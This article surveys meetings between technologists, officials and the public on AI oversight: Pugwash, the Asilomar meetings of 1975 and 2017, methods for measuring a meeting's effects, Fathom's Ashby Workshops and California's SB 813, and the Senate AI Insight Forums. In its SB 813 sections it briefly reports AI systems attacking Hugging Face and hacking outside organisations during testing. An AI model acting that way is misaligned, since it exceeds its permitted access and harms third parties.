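# Seminars and dialogues on AI oversight between technologists, policymakers and the public

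## What these meetings are and how their effects can be measured

Since the mid-2010s, think tanks, legislatures, churches and campaign groups have brought technologists together with officials, civil society groups and members of the public to discuss how to oversee artificial intelligence (AI). Such an event is generally called a convening, meaning a discussion among chosen people, usually hosted by an organisation with no power to decide the question. AI oversight covers the rules, checks and institutions by which people outside a developer's product team examine and constrain AI systems. Technologists build, study or manage those systems and speak from that knowledge. The other participants are non-specialists, such as legislators, clerics, trade unionists or randomly chosen citizens, who have no technical training in AI but may know far more than engineers about courts, parishes or factory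 floors.

Officials can write binding rules for AI but often cannot tell which technical claims to believe. Technologists understand the systems but were not elected to decide which risks the public should bear. The people the systems affect, such as job applicants screened by software, often have no part in writing the rules or building the systems. Organisers of these meetings hope that a day or two of discussion will narrow these gaps. A modest aim is for participants to agree on the facts and on what is in dispute, even if they don't agree on what to do. For example, a legislator and an engineer may still disagree about licensing but discover that they both accept the safety test behind it and are arguing about its cost.

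### How a meeting runs

Most organisers choose participants, brief them, moderate a discussion, produce a written record and follow it up. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, did all of this for a conference on AI in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. It invited leaders from universities and industry. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) recounts how its staff first read existing reports, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage AI and condensed the list into draft principles. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the draft heavily. At the conference, small groups debated the wording and sometimes produced several rival versions of one principle. The institute then surveyed all the participants on which versions they supported. The published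 list had 23 principles, each backed by at least 90 per cent of participants. The institute followed up by collecting signatures. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts that in March 2023 the institute cited the principles in an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

Other organisers replace part of the discussion with a simulation, in which participants play ministers or company executives who must make decisions under time pressure in an invented crisis. But the formats differ more in a few choices the organiser makes beforehand.

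Organisers choose whether to let outsiders listen. Many closed meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal the identity or affiliation of any speaker or other participant. Organisers who want stricter confidentiality can hold the event "off the record". Secrecy lets officials admit ignorance and employees criticise their employers. It also makes the meeting's effects harder to establish, because an idea is difficult to trace from a meeting to a law when its source is not named.

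An organiser who invites the participants can secure expertise and seniority, but can also settle much of the outcome in advance. The alternative is to select them at random. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes a mini-public as a group of randomly selected people who resemble the wider population in characteristics such as gender, education and geography. They learn about a policy question at length, discuss it and then write joint recommendations. The People's Panel on AI was one example. Random selection gives members a claim to represent the public that invited experts lack, but no power over whoever receives their recommendations.

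Organisers also have to decide whether they want to reach agreement or map disagreement. Agreement is easier to publicise, but it can hide participants' reservations. One of the Asilomar principles of 2017 was that, since there was no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and agreed with the sentence as written. But he told the organisers that it bothered him because it seemed to him to suggest that superhuman AI was close, which he thought a distraction from nearer problems such as job loss. A vote of 90 per cent does not record that kind of reservation, which would have been the main finding of a meeting meant to map disagreement.

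### Three precedents

The oldest model for these exchanges comes from the nuclear arms race. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and propose ways of reducing the danger. Twenty-two scientists attended the first conference, held in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. According to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*, members still take part as individuals, not as government representatives. Diplomats use the term "Track II dialogue" for unofficial talks like these between well-connected people from different states. Chinese and Western AI experts now hold such talks too.

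Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits Pugwash with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The movement won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a profile on the Nobel Prize website, says more cautiously that the conferences played "useful background roles" in preparing the treaties. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarised a review of the historical work for the funder Open Philanthropy. He found the claim strongest for the treaties of 1963 and 1972, because people closely involved in the negotiations had credited the conferences directly. If so, the effect cost little, since the American branch estimated its needs for 1963 at $50,000 and in most years managed on about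 half of that. Karnofsky added that a literature review is not a detailed case for impact. Rubinson (2019), the historian who wrote the review, says in *Pugwash literature review* that the private nature of the conferences is one of the obstacles to studying them.

Asilomar is famous for an earlier meeting, held there in February 1975. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA), and some feared they might create new diseases. In mid-1974 a group of American scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. About 140 scientists, joined by a few lawyers and officials and a large group of journalists, then met at Asilomar to decide whether to lift the halt. They concluded that the work should go ahead under strict guidelines, though some eminent colleagues loudly objected. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical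 research agency, issued such guidelines in 1976.

The biochemist Paul Berg, who organised the meeting and so is not a neutral source, credits it with two further effects in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004). He writes that the scientists gained the public's trust, partly because journalists made up more than a tenth of those present and could report the quarrels freely, and that the country avoided restrictive legislation. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian Luis Campos opened a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 by setting out three rival accounts of the 1975 meeting: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of good science, and an elitist attempt to escape regulation.

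The claims made for the 2017 meeting are smaller. Blue and Hogan, who criticise the meeting, accept that its principles were among the first on AI to address the public and that they set the agenda for later lists of principles. Thousands of people and organisations have signed them, but they are voluntary, and the influence Blue and Hogan describe is on what other people wrote.

### From satisfaction to decisions

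People can claim very different things as the effect of a meeting, such as a treaty, a funding agency's guidelines or a much-copied list. *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025) drew on more than 40 interviews with people who work to reduce nuclear danger and found that what they called impact varied just as widely. Some counted presenting their work at a conference. A Cameroonian campaigner counted a seat in national security discussions, because the government had previously excluded such groups. Others counted a change in the language of a debate, or a treaty. The possible effects of meetings on AI can be ranked by how much evidence is needed to show each one.

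Satisfaction is the easiest effect to measure, because the organiser only has to hand out a questionnaire at the end and report the result. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops*, for example, reports that nine out of ten respondents at an invitation-only AI meeting in 2025 said they would recommend it to a peer. This figure shows whether the guests thought their time was well spent, but not whether they learned anything.

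Organisers can easily test what participants learn, but they seldom do. They can ask a set of factual questions before and after the meeting. Asking people whether they feel better informed measures something closer to satisfaction. To measure changes in opinion, organisers need to ask the same survey questions before and after, ideally again some months later to see whether the change lasts, and compare the results with those of people who did not attend.

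Whether a meeting created relationships can be judged by what participants do later, such as whether a legislator's aide calls an engineer six months afterwards, and by whether the two would have met anyway. Pugwash has a good claim to having created relationships, since in 1957 American and Soviet scientists had almost no other occasion to talk about nuclear policy. It is much harder to credit one more dinner with a friendship in a capital city where the same fifty people attend every AI event.

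It is easy to check whether a meeting produced a joint text, but harder to tell whether it changed the signatories' views. An evaluator can compare the text with what each signatory had published before the meeting, and can search later documents for wording taken from the text. The Asilomar vote of 2017 is weak evidence that views changed, because the organisers chose the voters and every principle on the final list had at least 90 per cent support.

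The last kind of effect is a decision by someone with power, such as a statute, a budget, a treaty or a change in a company's release policy. Most funders want this effect, and claims about it most often go beyond the evidence. Other forces always influence a decision, and several organisations will usually claim credit for it. As Patricia Lewis of Chatham House told Onderco, "unless you're some kind of egomaniac, it's never just you". The effects are listed in order of difficulty, but a meeting need not produce them in that order, since a minister may act on a memo from an event that changed nobody's mind.

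### Why a survey needs a control group

Suppose an organiser surveys participants on whether the government should license powerful AI systems, and 50 per cent are in favour before the meeting and 60 per cent afterwards. The organiser announces that discussion raised support by 10 percentage points.

But suppose also that in the same week an AI system caused a well-publicised accident. A control group, meaning comparable people who did not attend, answered the same questions on the same two dates, and their support went from 50 to 56 per cent. Those 6 points cannot be the work of the meeting. The best estimate of its effect is the change among participants minus the change in the control group:

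(60 − 50) − (56 − 50) = 4 points.

More than half of the apparent effect came from news that reached everybody. A simple survey can also underestimate the effect. If the control group had fallen to 45, the meeting's effect would have been 15 points, more than the simple survey showed.

Comparing participants with non-participants gives a reliable measure of a meeting's effect only if the two groups are otherwise similar. People who accept an invitation to spend a weekend on AI policy differ from people who refuse, and their views might have diverged without any meeting. An organiser with 400 volunteers and 200 places can address this by drawing lots for the places and surveying both groups. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Annex A analytical methods for use within an evaluation*, part of the British government's guidance on evaluation, explains that random assignment removes systematic differences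 between the groups, including those nobody has thought to measure. Some differences will still arise by chance. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the gap between 60 and 56 per cent is about 14 points either way, so an effect of 4 points could not be distinguished from chance. Detecting it reliably from the final survey alone would take well over 2,000 people in each group, although surveying the same people before and after the meeting reduces the number needed.

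Evaluators have to design the evaluation before the first session, because they cannot go back later and measure what participants thought before they came. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* urges early planning for this reason. A Deliberative Poll is a mini-public with part of the evaluation built in. Its members answer the same survey before and after they read balanced material, question experts and talk in small groups. The better polls also survey a control group.

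### Tracing a decision back to a meeting

Evaluators cannot randomly choose who attends a closed dinner of twenty ministers and chief executives, and they have no comparison case to show what the Soviet Union would have done if Pugwash had never met. BetterEvaluation, an online library of evaluation methods, also warns that designs that rely on a comparison group may not suit efforts to influence policy, because the route to a decision is unpredictable and the goals change along the way.

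The usual substitute is process tracing. The evaluator lists each step by which the meeting is supposed to have led to the decision, then looks for the documents or testimony each step should have left behind. Evidence is stronger if it would be unlikely to exist were the account false. HM Treasury's annex distinguishes three strengths of evidence. A hoop test checks a basic requirement of the account, such as whether the minister received the meeting's report. Missing evidence makes the account very doubtful, while finding it helps only a little. A smoking gun, such as a draft bill with a paragraph copied from the report, would strongly support the account, but its absence would prove little because ministers rarely copy so openly. A straw in the wind, such as a friendly remark in a speech, barely changes the likelihood of the account either way.

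Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, quantifies the difference. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30 per cent belief that a meeting caused a clause in a law. If it did, the chance that the ministry received the meeting's report is 95 per cent. If it did not, the chance is still 60 per cent, because ministries receive many reports. Evidence of receipt therefore raises the belief only to 0.3 × 0.95 ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 40 per cent, while failing to find it lowers the belief to 5 per cent. Copied wording is 40 per cent likely if the meeting caused the clause and only 5 per cent likely if it did not. Finding it raises the initial 30 per cent belief to 77 per cent, and not finding it lowers the belief to 21 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but stating them lets a sceptic see which ones to dispute.

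Process tracing also needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the meeting. The *Process tracing briefing* from TASO, a British centre for evaluation in higher education, advises evaluators to set out plausible alternative outcomes before they collect data. If no other outcome was possible, the meeting made no difference, even if the documents are consistent with the claim that it did.

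The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows how much the method can establish. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that American scientists convinced Soviet colleagues, at Pugwash and in smaller meetings that grew out of it, that missile defences would speed up the arms race, and that these colleagues then convinced Soviet leaders. There is good evidence that the scientists were persuaded. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings, and two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to those talks. Soviet scientists had access to the leadership, so the claim that they persuaded it passes a hoop test. But very little survives of what they told the leaders, so there is no smoking gun. Pugwash probably mattered, but the treaty might have come without it, because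 the leaders may have concluded that missile defence did not work and traded away something of little value for an agreement they wanted anyway.

The same question applies to the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. Scientists had already asked the American national academies for guidelines in 1973, so some set of rules was likely even without the meeting. It is easier to credit the meeting with the content of the rules, which relied on containing organisms inside the laboratory, than with their existence.

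### Two standing objections

Critics of these meetings fear capture, in which a public process comes to serve the interests of the companies it is meant to constrain. This can happen without bad faith, because companies supply the experts and experts prefer questions they can answer. The 1975 meeting left ethics and biological weapons off its agenda and did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the long fight over modified crops to what the scientists excluded. Berg defends the exclusions by saying that those possibilities were still far off. Blue and Hogan make the same criticism of the 2017 meeting, which they say strengthened industry's hold on AI governance. But excluding companies would also exclude many of the people who know how the systems work.

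The other complaint is that talk takes the place of rules, because researchers who announce their own restraint give legislators a reason to wait. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the scientists of 1975 as performing responsibility in public before anyone could impose it on them. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that they were making public policy "in private". Congress passed no restrictive law, which Berg counts as a success and the critics count as the harm. The 1975 meeting did lead to rules of a sort, because the NIH required researchers it funded to follow its guidelines. No funder enforced the AI principles of 2017, so developers could ignore them without penalty.

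## The Ashby Workshops and California's law on independent AI verification

Some organisers of meetings on AI also campaign for laws. Fathom, the American nonprofit that runs the Ashby Workshops, brings officials, technologists and others to a resort in Virginia to discuss AI. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, a law Fathom had sponsored, under which the state will approve organisations that independently assess the risks of AI systems. Fathom credits conversations at the first workshop, in January 2025, with "launching and advancing" the policy model behind the law. Testing that claim means separating the workshop's influence on the law from that of the campaign that followed and of the AI incidents of mid-2026.

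### The workshops

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, and its president, Bri Treece, founded the organization. Treece had been chief operations officer of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, according to *A Deep Dive Into IVOs with Fathom's Bri Treece*, a podcast page from the Washington think tank CSIS. Fathom says it has "a strong bias toward action". Philanthropists fund its work, and it accepts no donations from corporations, including AI developers, or from foreign entities associated with "countries of concern". Its published funding policy does not name the philanthropists, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether any of them own large stakes in AI companies.

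The first workshop drew 180 people to Middleburg, about an hour from Washington. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, the head of the RAND Corporation and two former Republican congressmen. Over 150 people came to the second, in February 2026, according to Fathom's *The Paradoxes of Urgency* (2026). Some of the speakers that year worked further from technology policy, including the actor Alicia Vikander, the religion scholar Reza Aslan and the chief executive of the American Psychological Association. Neither event accepted applications to attend.

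Guests in 2026 spent three days in panels, small workshops, scenario exercises and a simulated negotiation, all under the Chatham House Rule. In one exercise, organisers asked them to respond to a world in which AI could do every job by 2030. Fathom reports that participants arrived thinking about unemployment insurance, a basic income and retraining, and left asking what human work is for. It suggests that this shift may have been the exercise's most important insight. Fathom published no survey of what the guests thought beforehand, so its account of how their opinions changed rests on the organiser's impression.

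In the simulation, guests played American and Chinese negotiators. They concluded that the best time for diplomacy might be when the United States has a technological lead, because China would then have the most to gain from a deal. They also found that they could not negotiate abroad until they had agreed on a policy at home. The second conclusion is more reliable, because the players experienced the domestic disagreement directly, whereas the first depends on how well they imagined Chinese interests.

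Fathom named two points of particularly strong consensus from 2025: the United States must lead the world in AI, and it needs programmes in AI literacy and education. Both were already familiar positions in Washington. The 2026 report covers disagreement in more detail. Former White House AI officials from the Biden and Trump administrations agreed that the stakes were high but differed over how much risk to accept. One wanted measures such as export controls, because the evidence pointed to continued AI progress. The other wanted policy that would still make sense if the technology developed differently. There was no agreement on what would happen to jobs, and a panellist's suggestion to prepare for AI as a very good substitute for workers caused visible discomfort. Republicans and Democrats agreed that fraud and child safety needed immediate attention.

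Nine in ten survey respondents said they would recommend the 2025 event, and nine in ten found "immense value" in the connections they made there. Fathom does not report how many of the 180 guests responded. If only 60 did, nine in ten would be 54 people, less than a third of the guests. Even if every guest had responded, the figures would measure only satisfaction.

### From regulatory markets to a bill

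The academic idea behind the law is older than Fathom's workshops. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, has long argued for what she calls regulatory markets. By 2019 she had applied the idea to AI with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic and was a guest at the first Ashby workshop.

In a regulatory market, the government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum acceptable rate of some harm. It licenses private regulators and requires companies to buy oversight from one of them. The private regulators choose their own methods and compete for customers, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that fails to deliver the outcome. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that supporters think this suits AI because developers understand their systems better than agencies do, and because detailed rules go out of date.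 Dean Ball, a policy writer who later became a fellow at Fathom, proposed a related scheme that he called private governance and compared to bank supervision.

Freedman's *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, written while SB 813 was new, gives the fullest account of how Fathom took up these ideas. Fathom's staff first looked at historical examples. American railway companies created standard time zones in 1883, 35 years before the federal government wrote them into law, and a private association of engineers has long set the technical standards of the internet. The staff concluded that private bodies could write good rules for a new technology. Fathom then ran polls, which it published in July and September 2024. About 65 per cent of voters said they would trust a coalition of AI companies, scholars and policy experts to develop guardrails for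 AI, compared with 50 per cent for the companies alone and 45 per cent for the federal government. Over several months Fathom discussed private governance with hundreds of people and began to design a scheme.

Freedman credits the January 2025 workshop with less than the event page does. Guests worried that proposals for governing AI were tied so closely to what current models could do that any rule might soon be obsolete. They also stressed patience and a willingness to get things wrong, which Freedman took to require a system that could correct its mistakes. He writes that these reflections moved Fathom towards regulatory markets, in which a private regulator can revise its methods without waiting for a legislature.

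Fathom called its version a multistakeholder regulatory organisation (MRO). A state would license MROs to audit and certify AI companies. Fathom's scheme was voluntary, whereas Hadfield's regulatory markets would compel companies to buy oversight. Certified developers would gain protection against negligence lawsuits over injury and property damage. Fathom's advisers recommended starting with negligence law partly because every state has it, and a standard of care defined in one state influences the others. Freedman hoped to spread the bill from state to state, producing a policy "that can be national, even if it's not federal". He said this in a news story that Senator Jerry McNerney's office reposted as *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*.

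### How the bill changed

McNerney, a Democrat in the California Senate, introduced SB 813 on 21 February 2025, less than two months after the workshop. Fathom was the bill's sponsor, which in California means the outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it. Over the next eighteen months the bill lost most of its distinctive features.

| Version | Who would approve the verifiers | What the verifiers would do | Effect in a lawsuit |
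|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The state attorney general | Certify AI models and applications under a plan the verifier wrote | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| April 2025, after amendment | The attorney general | The same | A presumption that the developer took due care, which evidence could overturn |
| January 2026 | A new state AI commission | Certify models and applications | No presumption among the listed provisions |
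| July 2026, after amendment | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | Assess whether systems go well beyond the legal minimum | An audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case |
| September 2026, enacted | The Government Operations Agency | Assess risks using methods disclosed in their applications | An audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case |

The bill's first version alarmed staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee, whose *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that puts certified self-driving software into its cars, notices serious safety faults and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover damages from the company or the developer only by proving intentional misconduct. Staff also expected verifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards. Under that version, the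 attorney general would have had to approve at least one MRO but could not have changed its plan, and each MRO would have audited its own independence from the industry.

Public-interest and business groups, which seldom agree, both opposed this version. The Consumer Attorneys of California, the Children's Advocacy Institute and other public-interest groups objected to the liability shield. TechNet, a technology trade association, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the criteria were vague and that industry had too small a role. The registered supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals. Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* reproduces an open letter signed by Hadfield and by Lessig, who had attended the workshop a few months earlier. McNerney agreed to weaken the shield, and the committee passed the bill by 10 votes to 0 in April 2025.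 The bill then stalled until January 2026, according to the dates in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

In January McNerney replaced the MROs with independent verification organisations (IVOs) under a new AI Standards and Safety Commission. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom and 21 individuals were still the only supporters, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had joined the opponents. The analysis no longer lists a presumption of due care among the bill's provisions, though one still appears in its older estimate of court costs. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

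The bill had more supporters by the time an Assembly committee heard it on 1 July, including the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, Children Now, Oakland Privacy and several AI safety groups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) no longer lists the consumer lawyers or the Children's Advocacy Institute as opponents. TechNet still opposed the bill and warned that developers would face conflicting standards in different states. The Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless McNerney amended it, because the Chamber doubted that seven commissioners could master AI in medicine, transport, finance and every other field.

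The legislature dropped the commission and the plan for two levels of state standards, a legal minimum and a more demanding safety standard. On 30 August the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 37 votes to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. That day he also signed Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

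### What the enacted law requires

SB 813 places most of its duties on the state. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish an application process and criteria for approving IVOs, and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must show their expertise and disclose the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can manage conflicts of interest and reach conclusions without being controlled by the company they assess. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. Approved IVOs must report annually on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding and governance.

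The law expressly does not require developers to hire an IVO, and it creates no liability merely for failing to meet a standard. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the independent verification organization (IVO) model, in which government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes, licensed private experts check whether AI systems meet them, and companies volunteer in return for a trusted signal and legal clarity. California enacted a process for approving the experts but left out the outcome standards, and the law's provision on evidence gives companies much less legal clarity than the legal shield originally proposed.

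The law also does not specify who will pick the verifier or pay for the work. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. A verifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, as the AI Frontiers essay argues. The essay recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, since insurers would lose money if they misjudged a risk. Anthropic has suggested public or pooled funding for evaluators.

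The cost of serious testing makes the problem harder. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate an incident in which an OpenAI system attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI provided the access free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR did the work with a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack.

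### The order and the roadmap

Nine days after signing the law, Newsom moved its main deadline eight months earlier, to 1 May 2027. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also directed officials to study several compulsory measures, such as stationing IVOs inside the laboratories of large developers and having them regularly test a "kill switch" for the most powerful models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) linked the order to alarm over rogue AI systems and noted that it revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

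The resulting roadmap appeared on 18 November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The state would also gain power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human input. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists Hadfield as one of four outside experts who advised on the roadmap. The proposals will need further legislation to become binding, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on them. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI noted that the roadmap leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers.

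SB 813 may therefore matter more than its voluntary terms suggest, because by September the state had a legal definition of an IVO and an agency ordered to approve some. Newsom could ask whether to make their use compulsory without first having to create the legal category.

### What the workshop contributed

Before the first workshop, Fathom had already polled voters, consulted widely and begun designing a system of private governance. Hadfield and Clark had published on the core idea years earlier. The workshop therefore cannot have originated the policy, but it may have moved Fathom from private governance in general to licensed private regulators that compete and revise their methods.

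The main evidence for this is Freedman's account. He has an interest in making the workshop look useful, but he wrote before there was a successful bill to credit to it, and he is specific about what guests said and what Fathom did next. The summary Fathom published in February 2025 offers less support because it does not mention private regulators, which is surprising if the conversations had just launched a model for them. Fathom could still have got the idea from a few guests without the whole group endorsing it. Dated drafts of Fathom's plan would help settle this. If the plan already included competing, licensed regulators in December 2024, the workshop added very little.

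Fathom also refined the design in a one-day exercise with the technical team at Transluce, an AI research organisation. Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes how experts in machine learning, law, cybersecurity and mental health acted out the verification process, then discussed two cases: an AI system that produced insecure computer code and one that encouraged self-harm. This exercise is at least as likely to have shaped the details of IVOs as the three-day conference, which covered topics ranging from fraud to the meaning of work.

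Others called for outside checks on AI independently of Fathom. Anthropic argued for third-party testing in March 2024 and expected some form of it to become a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on AI auditors on the same day that McNerney introduced SB 813 (California Legislature, *California Assembly Bill AB1405*, 2025). An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, would have required annual audits. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched a separate campaign for independent audits through a new institute, AVERI (Fortune, 2026).

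Illinois went further than California, which created a process for approving auditors but made using them voluntary. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, applies to companies that develop large AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they have complied with the law. Auditors can see whatever materials they reasonably need, and the attorney general can read their reports. The law leaves auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and does not adopt Fathom's model of state approval. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Some law on AI audits was therefore likely in 2026 even without the Ashby Workshops, but a law built around state-approved IVOs was much less likely without Fathom.

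The spread of the term supports that conclusion. Connecticut has enacted a pilot programme for up to five IVOs, Virginia has ordered a study of them, and bills in Ohio and the US Congress use the same name. Drafters working independently are unlikely to have all chosen such an awkward phrase. The shared wording is good evidence that Fathom's proposal spread, but it doesn't show whether the proposal was developed at a workshop or in Fathom's office.

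Fathom's campaign is much easier to document than the workshop's influence. Legislative staff named Fathom as the bill's sponsor or source at every stage. But the consumer groups dropped off the list of opponents only after the liability shield was removed, so concessions probably did more than persuasion to get the bill passed.

In late July and early August 2026, disclosures revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta systems had hacked outside organisations during testing. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. In an article on 8 August, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) cited the incidents to argue that AI companies should not evaluate themselves. The legislature passed the bill three weeks later. But the Senate had already approved an earlier version in January, and the Assembly committee had heard the bill on 1 July, so the incidents cannot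 explain how it got that far. They may explain why the bill lost its last seven opponents in the Senate, but it had also become much milder by then, and the vote alone is not enough to tell the two causes apart.

There is stronger evidence that the incidents prompted the executive order, which cites them as a reason for acting. McNerney also mentioned that week's warnings about AI when the governor signed the bill. In the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he credited the law to a recommendation by the governor's expert panel and did not mention the workshop. That panel's report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out four months after McNerney introduced the bill, so it may have helped the bill advance but cannot have inspired it. Tino Cuéllar,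 who co-wrote the report, had been a guest at Ashby. This link is only weak evidence of the workshop's influence, known in process tracing as a "straw in the wind", because Cuéllar then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and could have heard about third-party testing in many other places.

On this evidence the workshop probably influenced the design a little. The campaign, the concessions and the incidents account for nearly all the rest.

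### A host that also campaigns

Freedman can reasonably reply that a workshop should not be judged in isolation. Most good ideas from seminars go nowhere because nobody has the job of finding a legislator, answering objections and rewriting the text afterwards. The senators who held the AI Insight Forums of 2023 could draft bills themselves. A private host has no such power and must either campaign or hope that somebody else will. Fathom kept working on SB 813 for eighteen months, through several redesigns, and did so openly, with its name on the public analyses of the bill.

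But a host with a policy to promote has reasons to choose guests who like the policy, give it time on the agenda and find support for it in the discussion. The 2026 report recommends building "independent verification infrastructure" and names IVOs as the way to do it. Fathom does not say how many guests agreed. Under the Chatham House Rule, guests who disagreed can say so, but they cannot identify others who did. A legislator might easily read the recommendation as the view of 150 leaders without realizing that the host already held it.

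Fathom also had a more direct interest in the bill it sponsored, since it was asking the state to create a role it hoped to fill, with the power to grant companies protection from lawsuits. In 2025 it told legislative staff that it was one of only a handful of organisations with the expertise to qualify as an MRO. Three of the bill's opponents wondered whether anyone except Fathom could meet the requirements. Fathom's interest does not prove bad faith, since people who believe in a new institution often want to help run it. The final law sets stricter requirements for independence from the companies under assessment, but it does not prevent Fathom from applying.

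The usual concern about industry capture only partly applies here. Fathom takes no corporate money, and the technology trade associations fought its bill. But the original version would have given AI developers something very valuable, and it took consumer lawyers and committee staff to remove it. Neither group is among the 2025 workshop guests Fathom named. The bill got its adversarial scrutiny in the legislature, and a friendly gathering of invited guests is badly placed to provide that.

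Fathom could make its workshops more credible without giving up its campaigning by publishing the number of survey respondents, naming its donors and letting someone else write the summary of guests' conclusions. At the end of the 2026 workshop, it could also have held a secret ballot on whether states should license private verifiers and printed the result in the report. This would have taken almost no effort and broken no confidences.

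## The US Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023

Four US senators, who unlike Fathom could write laws themselves, hosted the AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. At these nine closed meetings, executives, researchers, union leaders and campaigners discussed AI in front of members of the Senate. Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then Senate majority leader, organised them with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four published a policy roadmap in May 2024. By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law on overseeing frontier AI (the most capable systems).

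### Why Schumer wanted more than hearings

At a congressional hearing, witnesses read opening statements and each member then gets about five minutes for questions. In a June 2023 speech transcribed by CSIS (2023), Schumer argued that AI would have changed into something new before hearings alone produced a policy. He said Congress had a long history with labour and health care but almost none with AI, and even the experts weren't sure which questions policymakers should ask. He wanted people who disagreed to sit round one table and do "years of work in a matter of months". Committees would keep holding hearings, and would write the bills once their chairs had heard from the forums.

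The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, gave the further reason in the roadmap that AI does not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction. They held three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last of them classified, before starting the forums.

The hosts moderated the forums and invited every senator and relevant Senate staff, but excluded the press and the public. The opening forum lasted a whole day, while later ones lasted two or three hours and often had two halves, such as an hour on risks and an hour on remedies. Guests also submitted written statements, which Schumer's office put online. For example, statements from 16 of the 17 guests at the forum on AI risk are public. The roadmap links to none from the opening forum, which drew by far the most senators. The only public accounts of the discussions are the hosts' short summaries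 and what guests told reporters.

Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, interviewed guests after most of the sessions. At the risk forum, she reports, Schumer gave each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)", the probability that highly advanced AI ends in catastrophe, and a matching "p(hope)". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that the outcome was a decision to be made, not something to forecast like the weather. He also noticed that the guests who gave a p(doom) of zero were almost exactly those with money at stake. Reporters at a public hearing could have checked his observation against each guest's answer.

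### Who came

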